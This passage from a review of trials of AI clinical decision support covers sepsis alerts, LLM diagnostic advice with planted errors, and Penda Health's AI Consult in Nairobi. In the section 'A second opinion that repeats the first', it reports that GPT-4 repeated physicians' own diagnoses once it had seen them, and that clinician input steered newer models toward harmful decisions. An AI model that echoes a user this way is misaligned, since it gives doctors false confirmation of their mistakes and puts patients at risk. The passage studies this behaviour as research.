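In the US trial, patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. A pharmacist and the treating staff both received an automatic message, so part of the benefit may have come from involving a second person who could speed up the antibiotics. In the Thai trial, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The hospital already gave antibiotics quickly, which left less room for improvement.

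These trials are better evidence than the TREWS comparison that introducing an alert can speed up treatment. But both are small, and their results cover only patients who had sepsis, so they leave out the time staff spent on false alarms and any unnecessary antibiotics that followed. Such trials are also rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies in emergency care had measured any effect on treatment or patients.

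In another study, hospital mortality from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after nurses in emergency care began receiving deep-learning alerts, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. Staff also completed the recommended treatment steps more often. The study was a before-and-after comparison, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

The best evidence on designing alerts for teamwork concerns general deterioration, of which sepsis is one cause. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a system that encouraged nurses to talk to the doctor about changing a patient's care. The researchers ran it for almost 10,000 patients and focused on 963 whose scores were close to the threshold for an alert. Patients just above and just below it should be very similar, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. Emergency calls, transfers to intensive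 care and similar events fell by 10.4% in this group. The result may not apply to patients with much higher scores, since the team may already know they are in danger.

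## Diagnosis with a language model: trials with right and wrong answers

A sepsis alert concerns a single condition, but a doctor who asks an LLM about a puzzling patient gets something closer to a colleague's opinion, with several possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and suggestions for further tests. The answer is usually just as well written when it is wrong, so the doctor has to check its claims.

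Most trials of diagnostic advice from language models have used written vignettes. The main ones tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Llama 4, which OpenAI and Meta have since replaced. The models' scores are therefore out of date, but how physicians responded to right and wrong advice may have changed less.

### How the first trial scored physicians

In a trial in November and December 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and the other half had only those sources. The vignettes described real patients and were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have seen the answers in training.

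For each patient, the physicians named three possible diagnoses and listed the findings that supported or opposed each one. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers out of 19 without knowing which group each physician was in.

| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support them | 6 |
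| Findings that oppose them | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

Most points are for the evidence, so a physician who reasoned well but chose the wrong final diagnosis could still score 17 out of 19, or 89%. Later trials used this scale or a similar one. A difference of 10 percentage points on this scale is about two points per case and does not mean 10 more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients.

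### GPT-4 alone did better than physicians using it

The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and its advantage over the physicians without it was 16 points (2 to 30). That interval is wide because the researchers ran GPT-4 through the six cases only three times. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, since an LLM can list findings thoroughly in seconds, while a physician has limited time to write.

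The physicians therefore had access to a system that did better than they did, but gained almost nothing from it. Every surviving transcript showed that the physician had used it. They may have read good advice and rejected it, which would be under-reliance. Or they may never have received advice as good as GPT-4 gave the researchers, who had refined their prompt and always entered the whole case. The physicians had no training in writing prompts and could ask whatever they liked.

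Goh and colleagues thought the prompts might explain the gap, and suggested training physicians in prompting or building ready-made prompts into the software. Their trial could not show whether this was the cause because the physicians did not record a diagnosis before consulting GPT-4. The physicians also worked from vignettes, so they did not have to question or examine a patient, whereas clinicians at the Nairobi clinics used an LLM during real visits.

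Goh's team published a better result in 2025, from a trial of GPT-4 on decisions about patients' care. The physicians received information about each patient in stages, which is closer to how a case unfolds in practice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not outperform GPT-4 alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes the improvement as modest.

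### Planted errors in Pakistan

The Goh trials compared GPT-4's advice with no advice, whereas Qazi and colleagues compared right advice with partly wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They ran their trial in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025 with 44 registered physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

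Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. A control group of 22 could see GPT-4o's recommendations with no added errors. The other 22 could see recommendations for the same vignettes, but the researchers had added errors to three of them. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were "subtle yet clinically significant", and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them. The vignettes came in random order so that the physicians could not learn which ones to distrust.

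Physicians in both groups could also use conventional sources and were free to ignore GPT-4o. NEJM Clinician, which summarises new research for doctors, reports that about 70% of each group consulted GPT-4o. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had seen.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
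|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The 14-point difference probably understates how much a wrong recommendation lowered the scores of physicians who read it. The score is an average over six vignettes, but the two groups received different advice on only three. If they did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed vignettes was about 28 points. If the 30% who never consulted GPT-4o also lost nothing, the loss among those who did was about 40 points. Scores varied more in the group given advice with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), which makes sense if some answers went badly wrong and others were unaffected.

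In practice, though, advice is unlikely to be wrong half the time. If one recommendation in 10 were wrong and each wrong one caused a 28-point loss, the average loss would be only 2.8 points. But rarer errors might be harder to catch, because physicians would have less reason to look for them.

The trial is convincing evidence that wrong advice harms diagnosis even when physicians have had training and can ignore the advice. Random assignment makes other explanations for so large a difference unlikely. But with only 22 physicians in each group, the trial was too small to show whether some kinds of physician, such as the more experienced, resisted the errors better than others.

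### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that false information ordinarily has this effect. A physician might make the same mistake after reading a wrong statement in a textbook or hearing one from a senior colleague, and nobody would call that automation bias.

The objection is valid. The results show that the content of the advice mattered, but because all of it came from the same source, they can't show whether it mattered that the source was a machine. Some deference was also reasonable, since the participants had learned to use a system that is often right and had no warning about which answers contained errors.

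A control group that saw the same errors under a colleague's name would decide the matter. The wording would have to be identical, and physicians would again be free to ignore it. Each source would also need an error-free version, to measure how many points the errors cost:

Effect of the AI label = points lost to errors labelled as AI − points lost to the same errors labelled as a colleague's

If physicians lost 14 points whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If they lost 14 points with the AI label and 9 with the colleague's, the AI label would account for 5 of the 14. The researchers would have to describe both sources as equally accurate, because physicians would be sensible to defer more to a source that is more often right. Vinas's experiments on the invented disease also lacked this kind of comparison.

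Whether a doctor would have believed a colleague too makes little difference to the patient, but it matters for choosing a remedy. Lowering doctors' expectations of AI could help if they trust machines too much. If they are simply bad at spotting plausible errors, it would be more useful to show them which statements to check, whoever wrote them.

A more practical question is whether partly wrong advice is worse than none, but answering it would require a group with no advice. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests it may not be. Among the 58 physicians who completed it, those with an LLM scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). If the physicians in Qazi's trial would have scored as low without GPT-4o, even the group with planted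 errors may have been better off with it. The comparison is loose because the vignettes may have differed in difficulty and the physicians in ability.

### Whether AI training protects physicians

Everyone in Qazi's trial had taken the 20-hour course, so such training does not fully protect physicians from wrong advice, but it may still reduce the harm. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign some physicians to take the course and then show both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

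The earlier Pakistani trial has the same limitation, because physicians in both groups had learned to use an LLM. Those with the LLM gained 27.5 points, far more than the 2 points that Goh's untrained physicians gained, but training is only one possible reason for the difference. Goh's physicians had much less room to improve, because they already scored 74% without GPT-4, compared with 42.6% for the physicians without an LLM in the Pakistani trial. The trained physicians with the LLM still scored 11.5 points below the LLM alone.

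Practice with LLMs does not clearly protect physicians from bad advice either. In Goh's trial, the estimated effect of GPT-4 on scores was 5 points (−7 to 16) among physicians who used LLMs more than once a month and −0.5 points (−8 to 7) among the rest. These estimates are too imprecise to show that experience helped. They also measure the overall benefit of advice, and a physician can become better at getting good answers from an LLM without becoming better at recognising bad ones.

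### Accuracy figures and warning colours

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tested whether a warning beside each recommendation would reduce automation bias. They call the warning a behavioural nudge because it changes how people see a choice but leaves them free to decide. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-5.1. This time both groups received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

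The physicians in the nudge group also saw two pieces of information. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second was a confidence rating for the recommendation in front of them, with a traffic-light colour. Lahore University of Management Sciences registered the rules for the colours before the trial began. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate the recommendation, and their average determined the colour:

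| Average confidence of the three models | Colour |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy | Red |
| Above its usual accuracy but below 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the three ratings were 95%, 90% and 70%, their average would be 85%, so the light would be red. Green requires complete confidence from all three models, so a lot of correct advice could carry an orange or even a red light.

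The nudge group scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, although the true benefit could be quite small. An average score also can't show whether physicians rejected more of the correct advice as well as more of the wrong advice. That matters because the warning could be useful in the trial and harmful in a clinic:

Net effect = (share of advice that is wrong × points gained on it) − (share that is right × points lost on it)

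Suppose the warning raised scores by 20 points when the advice was wrong but lowered them by 5 when it was right. With half the advice wrong, as in the trial, the net gain would be 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 points, almost exactly what Qazi and colleagues found. If only one recommendation in 10 was wrong, the same warning would lower the average score by 2.5 points. In this example, the warning helps only if more than 20% of the advice is wrong. If it did not lower scores when the advice was right, it would always help. A hospital would therefore need to know how the warning affects scores when the advice is right before adopting the warning.

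The planted errors may also have made the warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. A researcher had altered the recommendations, so the models that rated them had a reasonable chance of detecting the errors. When GPT-5.1 makes an error of its own, it may also rate that error with high confidence, and other models may make the same error. The light beside the wrong answer would then be orange or green.

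The trial tested the accuracy figure and the colours together, so the 7.6 points can't be divided between them. The colours also gave physicians new information, because two other companies' models had helped to produce them. Some of the benefit may have come from this second opinion rather than from how the screen presented it.

### Asking the model first or answering first

Another possible remedy is to have physicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking the AI first. The trial tested 70 US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025, using Goh's vignettes and scoring. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions but no additional training.

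In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read GPT-4's analysis before giving their own. In the answer-first group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources, pasted in the case and their answers, and could then revise those answers. The system could also show a table comparing the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticising each one. The answer-first group's initial answers provided the score for conventional resources.

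| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | |
| Own answer first, then GPT-4 | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| GPT-4 first | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15.0) |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% | Not reported |

The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the answer-first group, but the difference could be chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). The gap was larger for the final diagnosis and next steps, at 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). Participants who committed to an answer first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who asked GPT-4 first, but this difference could also be chance.

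Physicians without AI did about equally well in the two trials, but both AI groups in the later trial gained much more than Goh's physicians had. Everett and colleagues credit the design of their system. One simple reason may be that participants were told to paste in the whole case, which supports the idea that Goh's physicians often failed to get GPT-4's best advice. But participants in the later trial also had more experience with LLMs, and those in the answer-first group looked at every case twice, which may have improved their answers a little even without AI.

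These results do not mean that asking the AI first is safer. GPT-4 scored 12 points higher than physicians working without it, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Any harm from seeing its answer first would appear in cases where it was wrong. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and did not report how often physicians rejected correct advice, so the trial can't show whether either order led to more appropriate reliance.

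*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports some evidence that both lay people and physicians defer more to an AI when they see its suggestion before forming a view. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when an LLM's explanation came first.

In the answer-first group, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted GPT-4, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Some of the declines may be due to over-reliance, but a physician could also have misunderstood good advice.

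### A second opinion that repeats the first

Another drawback of answering first is that the physician's answer can influence the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, they compared GPT-4's lists with the diagnoses that physicians in the answer-first group had entered. GPT-4 listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in only 3% when it had not.

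GPT-4 was therefore partly repeating what the physician had told it. LLMs tend to agree with the user (sycophancy), so a doctor who has made a mistake may receive what looks like independent confirmation. In the answer-first group, 97% of physicians said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses, and some of that confidence was probably unjustified.

The problem extends beyond GPT-4. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 versions of newer reasoning models, using 61 published case records and 92 real exchanges between clinicians and AI. What the clinician wrote could move a model toward an accurate decision or a harmful one. This influence is useful when the clinician has noticed something important, but it makes the model a poor check on the clinician's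 mistakes.

Software could avoid much of this by recording the physician's answer but withholding it from the model until the model has given its own. The physician would still have to commit to a view, and the model could compare the two answers afterwards. Everett's system put the case and the physician's answer in the same message and relied on an instruction to keep them separate, which evidently did not work.

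### Citations and the model's own mistakes

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often physicians accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, which neither the nudge trial nor Everett's did. The wrong advice came from the model's own errors. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that used Llama-4 Scout and cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answer.

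The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases (a relative AI reliance of 0.64). When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (a relative self-reliance of 0.65). The two scores add up to 1.29, compared with the 1 expected from someone who switches indiscriminately, so the physicians could to some extent tell good advice from bad.

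The physicians still rejected more than a third of the correct advice that could have helped them. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of these decisions, so they would have done better on average by always accepting its answer. This was not complementarity, although the physicians did reject some wrong advice.

The citations had a strong influence on which advice they accepted:

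| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated it saw a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Asking them to check the sources did not prevent this, just as heatmaps did not protect the clinicians in Jabbour's study from biased predictions.

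The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because the researchers did not vary them at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The figure of 15 in 23 is also imprecise. A better test would show physicians the same wrong answers with and without citations. It would also include right answers, to detect whether physicians were becoming suspicious of every answer.

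## AI Consult in Nairobi: a language model that checks clinicians' notes

Physicians in the vignette trials sometimes followed wrong advice from an LLM, but no patient depended on their answers. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an LLM during real visits. Its AI Consult software checks a clinician's notes while the patient is still there and warns of possible mistakes.

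Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training followed by a year of supervised practice. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask. They may therefore gain more from a second opinion than the US physicians in Goh's and Everett's trials.

### From typed notes to a coloured signal

In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs automatically:

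1. The clinical officer fills in one part of the patient's record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescriptions, and moves on to the next.
2. The record system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o without the patient's name. It adds instructions that summarise local guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems.
3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
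4. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer doesn't have to follow it.
5. If the officer changes the entry, GPT-4o checks it again.

In one visit that Korom and colleagues describe, a mother brought in a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The child was not dehydrated, and a stool test found no blood or parasites. The officer diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, an antibiotic that also treats some parasites. The officer then received a red alert recommending that the metronidazole be stopped because nothing in the notes justified it. The officer removed the drug and added instructions on how much fluid to give after each loose stool.

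As with the safety net in the German mammography study, the officer forms a view before seeing the advice, and the record keeps both the draft and the final version. But GPT-4o receives only what the officer types, so it may give a green tick to a sensible plan based on a poor examination.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also produced too many red alerts about incomplete histories, so Penda raised the threshold to avoid alert fatigue.

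### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579 (20,589 with AI Consult and 18,990 without). They treated February as a settling-in period and based the main results on March and April.

A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed a random sample of 5,666 records. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

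| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The error rates in the table are calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. For example, the tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. This was a 12.7% reduction, so the rate without the tool was about 57 per 100.

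Even with the tool, reviewers found a treatment error in about half of visits. Pairs of reviewers who read the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but such disagreement would tend to hide a benefit rather than create a false one. A more serious limitation is that the reviewers judged only the records and never saw the patients. By the end of the study, notes were typically about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without it, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes about the same care. Fuller notes are less likely to explain why officers with the tool also prescribed fewer wrong medicines.

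The tool also made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without it. At that pace, an officer who saw patients continuously would see about a fifth fewer.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the reviewers and employed several of the authors. Most of the other authors worked for Penda. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* also notes that the paper had not completed peer review. Random assignment gave some protection against bias, as did using reviewers who did not know which group they were rating, but the result still needed an independent test.

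### Coaching and unresolved red alerts

Korom and colleagues also measured how often officers acted on the alerts. They counted a visit as "left in red" if GPT-4o's last check of any part of the record was red. GPT-4o ran the same checks for officers without the tool, but the software hid the results so that the researchers could see how many problems would remain without alerts.

| Share of visits | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
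|---|---|---|
| Left in red at the start | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red after coaching began | 20% | 40% |
| First draft triggered a red alert, at the start | 45% | 45–50% |
| First draft triggered a red alert, at the end | 35% | 45–50% |

At first, officers who could see the alerts left about as many unresolved as officers who could not. Penda had reviewed the alerts and thought most were good, so it set out to change the officers' behaviour. Experienced colleagues at each clinic coached the others and discussed cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda also told officers their left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who did well.

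The share left in red then fell to 20%. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because Penda had also made the software faster and the alerts more reliable. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in February (−3.0 to 11.1) to 12.7% in the main period, but the intervals for the two estimates overlap. To measure the effect of coaching, Penda would have to give everyone the tool and coach only a random half. Some officers also seem to have responded little to coaching, since the share left in red rose again towards the end among those who ignored the most alerts.

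Coaching of this kind could encourage over-reliance, because officers can lower their left-in-red rate by following bad advice as well as good. The reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment signal was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The colours are informative, but the reviewers saw no error in nearly a third of the treatment plans left in red, so an officer who tried to clear every alert might sometimes change a sound plan. A green tick is also weak reassurance, given the 34% error rate.

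Korom and colleagues interpret the fall in first-draft alerts as a sign that officers had learned to avoid mistakes before the software pointed them out. This is plausible, and the fall also appeared when they looked only at treatment. But some officers may only have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts. The researchers also never switched the tool off for these officers, so the study can't show whether the better habits would last without it.

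Two patients died, one in each group. The first was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool. GPT-4o had produced several red alerts recommending closer checks of the heart and lungs, but the software hid them. The second was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. Red alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but this was early in the settling-in period, when alerts did not always appear on screen, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

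Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. They made this judgement with hindsight, and two deaths are far too few to compare the groups. The infant's death shows that an alert can fail because of a display problem, and a log of ignored alerts might wrongly record that failure as the clinician's choice.

### A trial of patients' health

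The second study began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients. This time, the officers got no additional incentives to use the tool.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing, analysing or reporting the trial.

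The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning to a clinic with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians decided which events counted. Neither group knew which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The unadjusted odds ratio is about 1.08, so the odds of failure were slightly higher with AI. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which points towards a benefit.

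The likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while Pipeline contributed 90 with AI and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at some clinics whatever the officers do, the group with more patients there will look worse. Two invented clinics show how this can happen:

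| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The AI group does better at each of these clinics but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients attend the clinic with more failures. Adjustment corrects this by comparing patients within the same clinic, so the adjusted result is the better estimate. The tool also looked beneficial in 14 of the 16 real clinics when each was estimated separately.

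The adjusted result does not establish a benefit. Its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so the tool might have helped a good deal, done nothing or done slight harm. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which it notes was not statistically significant. That figure is the adjusted reduction in odds, although the AI group had eight more failures than the comparison group.

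Agweyu and colleagues also found no sign that the tool caused serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the group without it died or went to hospital, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The counts below come from a flow diagram by Agweyu and colleagues that traces each alert from the quality of the advice to the officer's response.

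| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

Officers rejected 17 of the 42 pieces of advice that the panel considered somewhat unsafe or unsafe (40%), compared with 206 of the 918 it considered safe (22%). This suggests they had some ability to tell safe advice from unsafe advice. But they completely followed nine of the 42 (21%), about the same share as for safe advice. The percentages for unsafe advice are imprecise because they are based on only 42 pieces of advice.

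Officers therefore followed 25 of the 42 at least partly. That count may overstate the danger, because an officer who partly followed advice could have used only the sensible part. The diagram doesn't show which part they used.

An earlier review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had used the button version. GPT-4o gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of these visits, and clinicians adopted it fully in 25 and partly in 42. Follow-up found that none of these patients had come to harm. In 62% of all visits, clinicians made no changes in response to the advice, even though nearly all of it agreed with local guidelines.

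In the trial, the panel thought the officer's response to the red alert was justified in only 28.4% of cases. The figure depended heavily on whether the officer had obeyed:

| Officer's response | Panel called it justified |
|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 of 195 (92%) |
| Followed partly | 86 of 573 (15%) |
| Not followed | 18 of 232 (8%) |

The panel considered 716 responses unjustified. In 701 of them, the officer had followed the advice only partly or not at all, so by the panel's standard the main problem was under-reliance. Officers also over-relied on unsafe advice, but much less often, because little of the advice was unsafe.

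The panel may have been too strict about partial responses. Its members read the record afterwards, and an officer might have had a good reason that nobody wrote down, such as a medicine being out of stock or a patient being unable to pay for a test. In Penda's 2025 survey, one clinician complained about red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The 232 cases in which officers took none of the advice are stronger evidence of under-reliance, since the panel rated 206 of those recommendations safe.

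### Better notes and patients' health

The panel also rated 2,000 records from the trial. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI. These ratings support the 2025 findings, but more specific checks of care did not show the same improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42% received the right antibiotic treatment with AI and 46% without it. With AI, officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they checked, compared with 5.5% without it.

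Both differences could be due to chance. Officers could also copy text from AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care.

Even a real improvement in care might have little effect on treatment failure. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better without treatment. The child with diarrhoea would probably have recovered with or without metronidazole. Removing it spared the child possible side effects and avoided unnecessary antibiotic use, but neither benefit would normally show up in a phone call two weeks later.

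Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later diagnosed a heart defect. Without the alert, the cold might have cleared up and the visit would have counted as a success despite the missed defect. One officer's story can't show how often this happens.

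Good care can make some outcomes look worse. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those given an inappropriate one. Korom and colleagues suggest that some patients wanted medicine they didn't need and looked elsewhere when they didn't get it. If an officer correctly refuses an antibiotic, the patient may therefore go to another clinic, and the visit can look like a failure of treatment.

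The comparison between officers was probably also weaker than it looked, because those without AI Consult worked alongside colleagues who had it, and some may have used it themselves in the earlier study. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, so they may have had less room to improve than clinicians elsewhere.

A rough calculation shows that AI Consult could prevent many treatment errors but few treatment failures. Suppose it prevents treatment errors in seven out of 100 visits, as the 2025 study suggests, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within 14 days. The tool would then prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients, reducing the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.86%.

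The trial could not have detected so small a change. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference:

Patients per group = 7.84 × 1.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the failure rate without AI, and p₂ is the failure rate with it. The factor of 1.5, which the researchers used in their own planning, is included because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar outcomes.

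| Failure rate without AI | Failure rate with AI | Patients needed in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | about 7,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.8% | about 219,000 |

The middle row is close to the trial's adjusted estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A trial of that size would also need more clinical officers than Penda has. The factor of 1.5 assumes about 90 patients per officer, so 32,000 patients would require around 360 officers, and Penda has just over 100. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

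Deaths and hospital admissions matter more than treatment failure but are even rarer. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them. A smaller trial might detect a benefit if it enrolled only high-risk patients, such as infants with signs of serious infection, because a mistake in their care is more likely to have consequences that researchers can measure within weeks.

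## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool: risk scores at a child-abuse hotline

Child-protection workers rarely get as clear an answer as the Nairobi researchers, who could phone patients two weeks after a visit and ask whether they had recovered. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh, hotline staff have had a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help them decide which reports to investigate. The county has let outside researchers examine its records and watch its staff at work, so there is unusually detailed evidence on how caseworkers use the score.

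### From a phone call to a score

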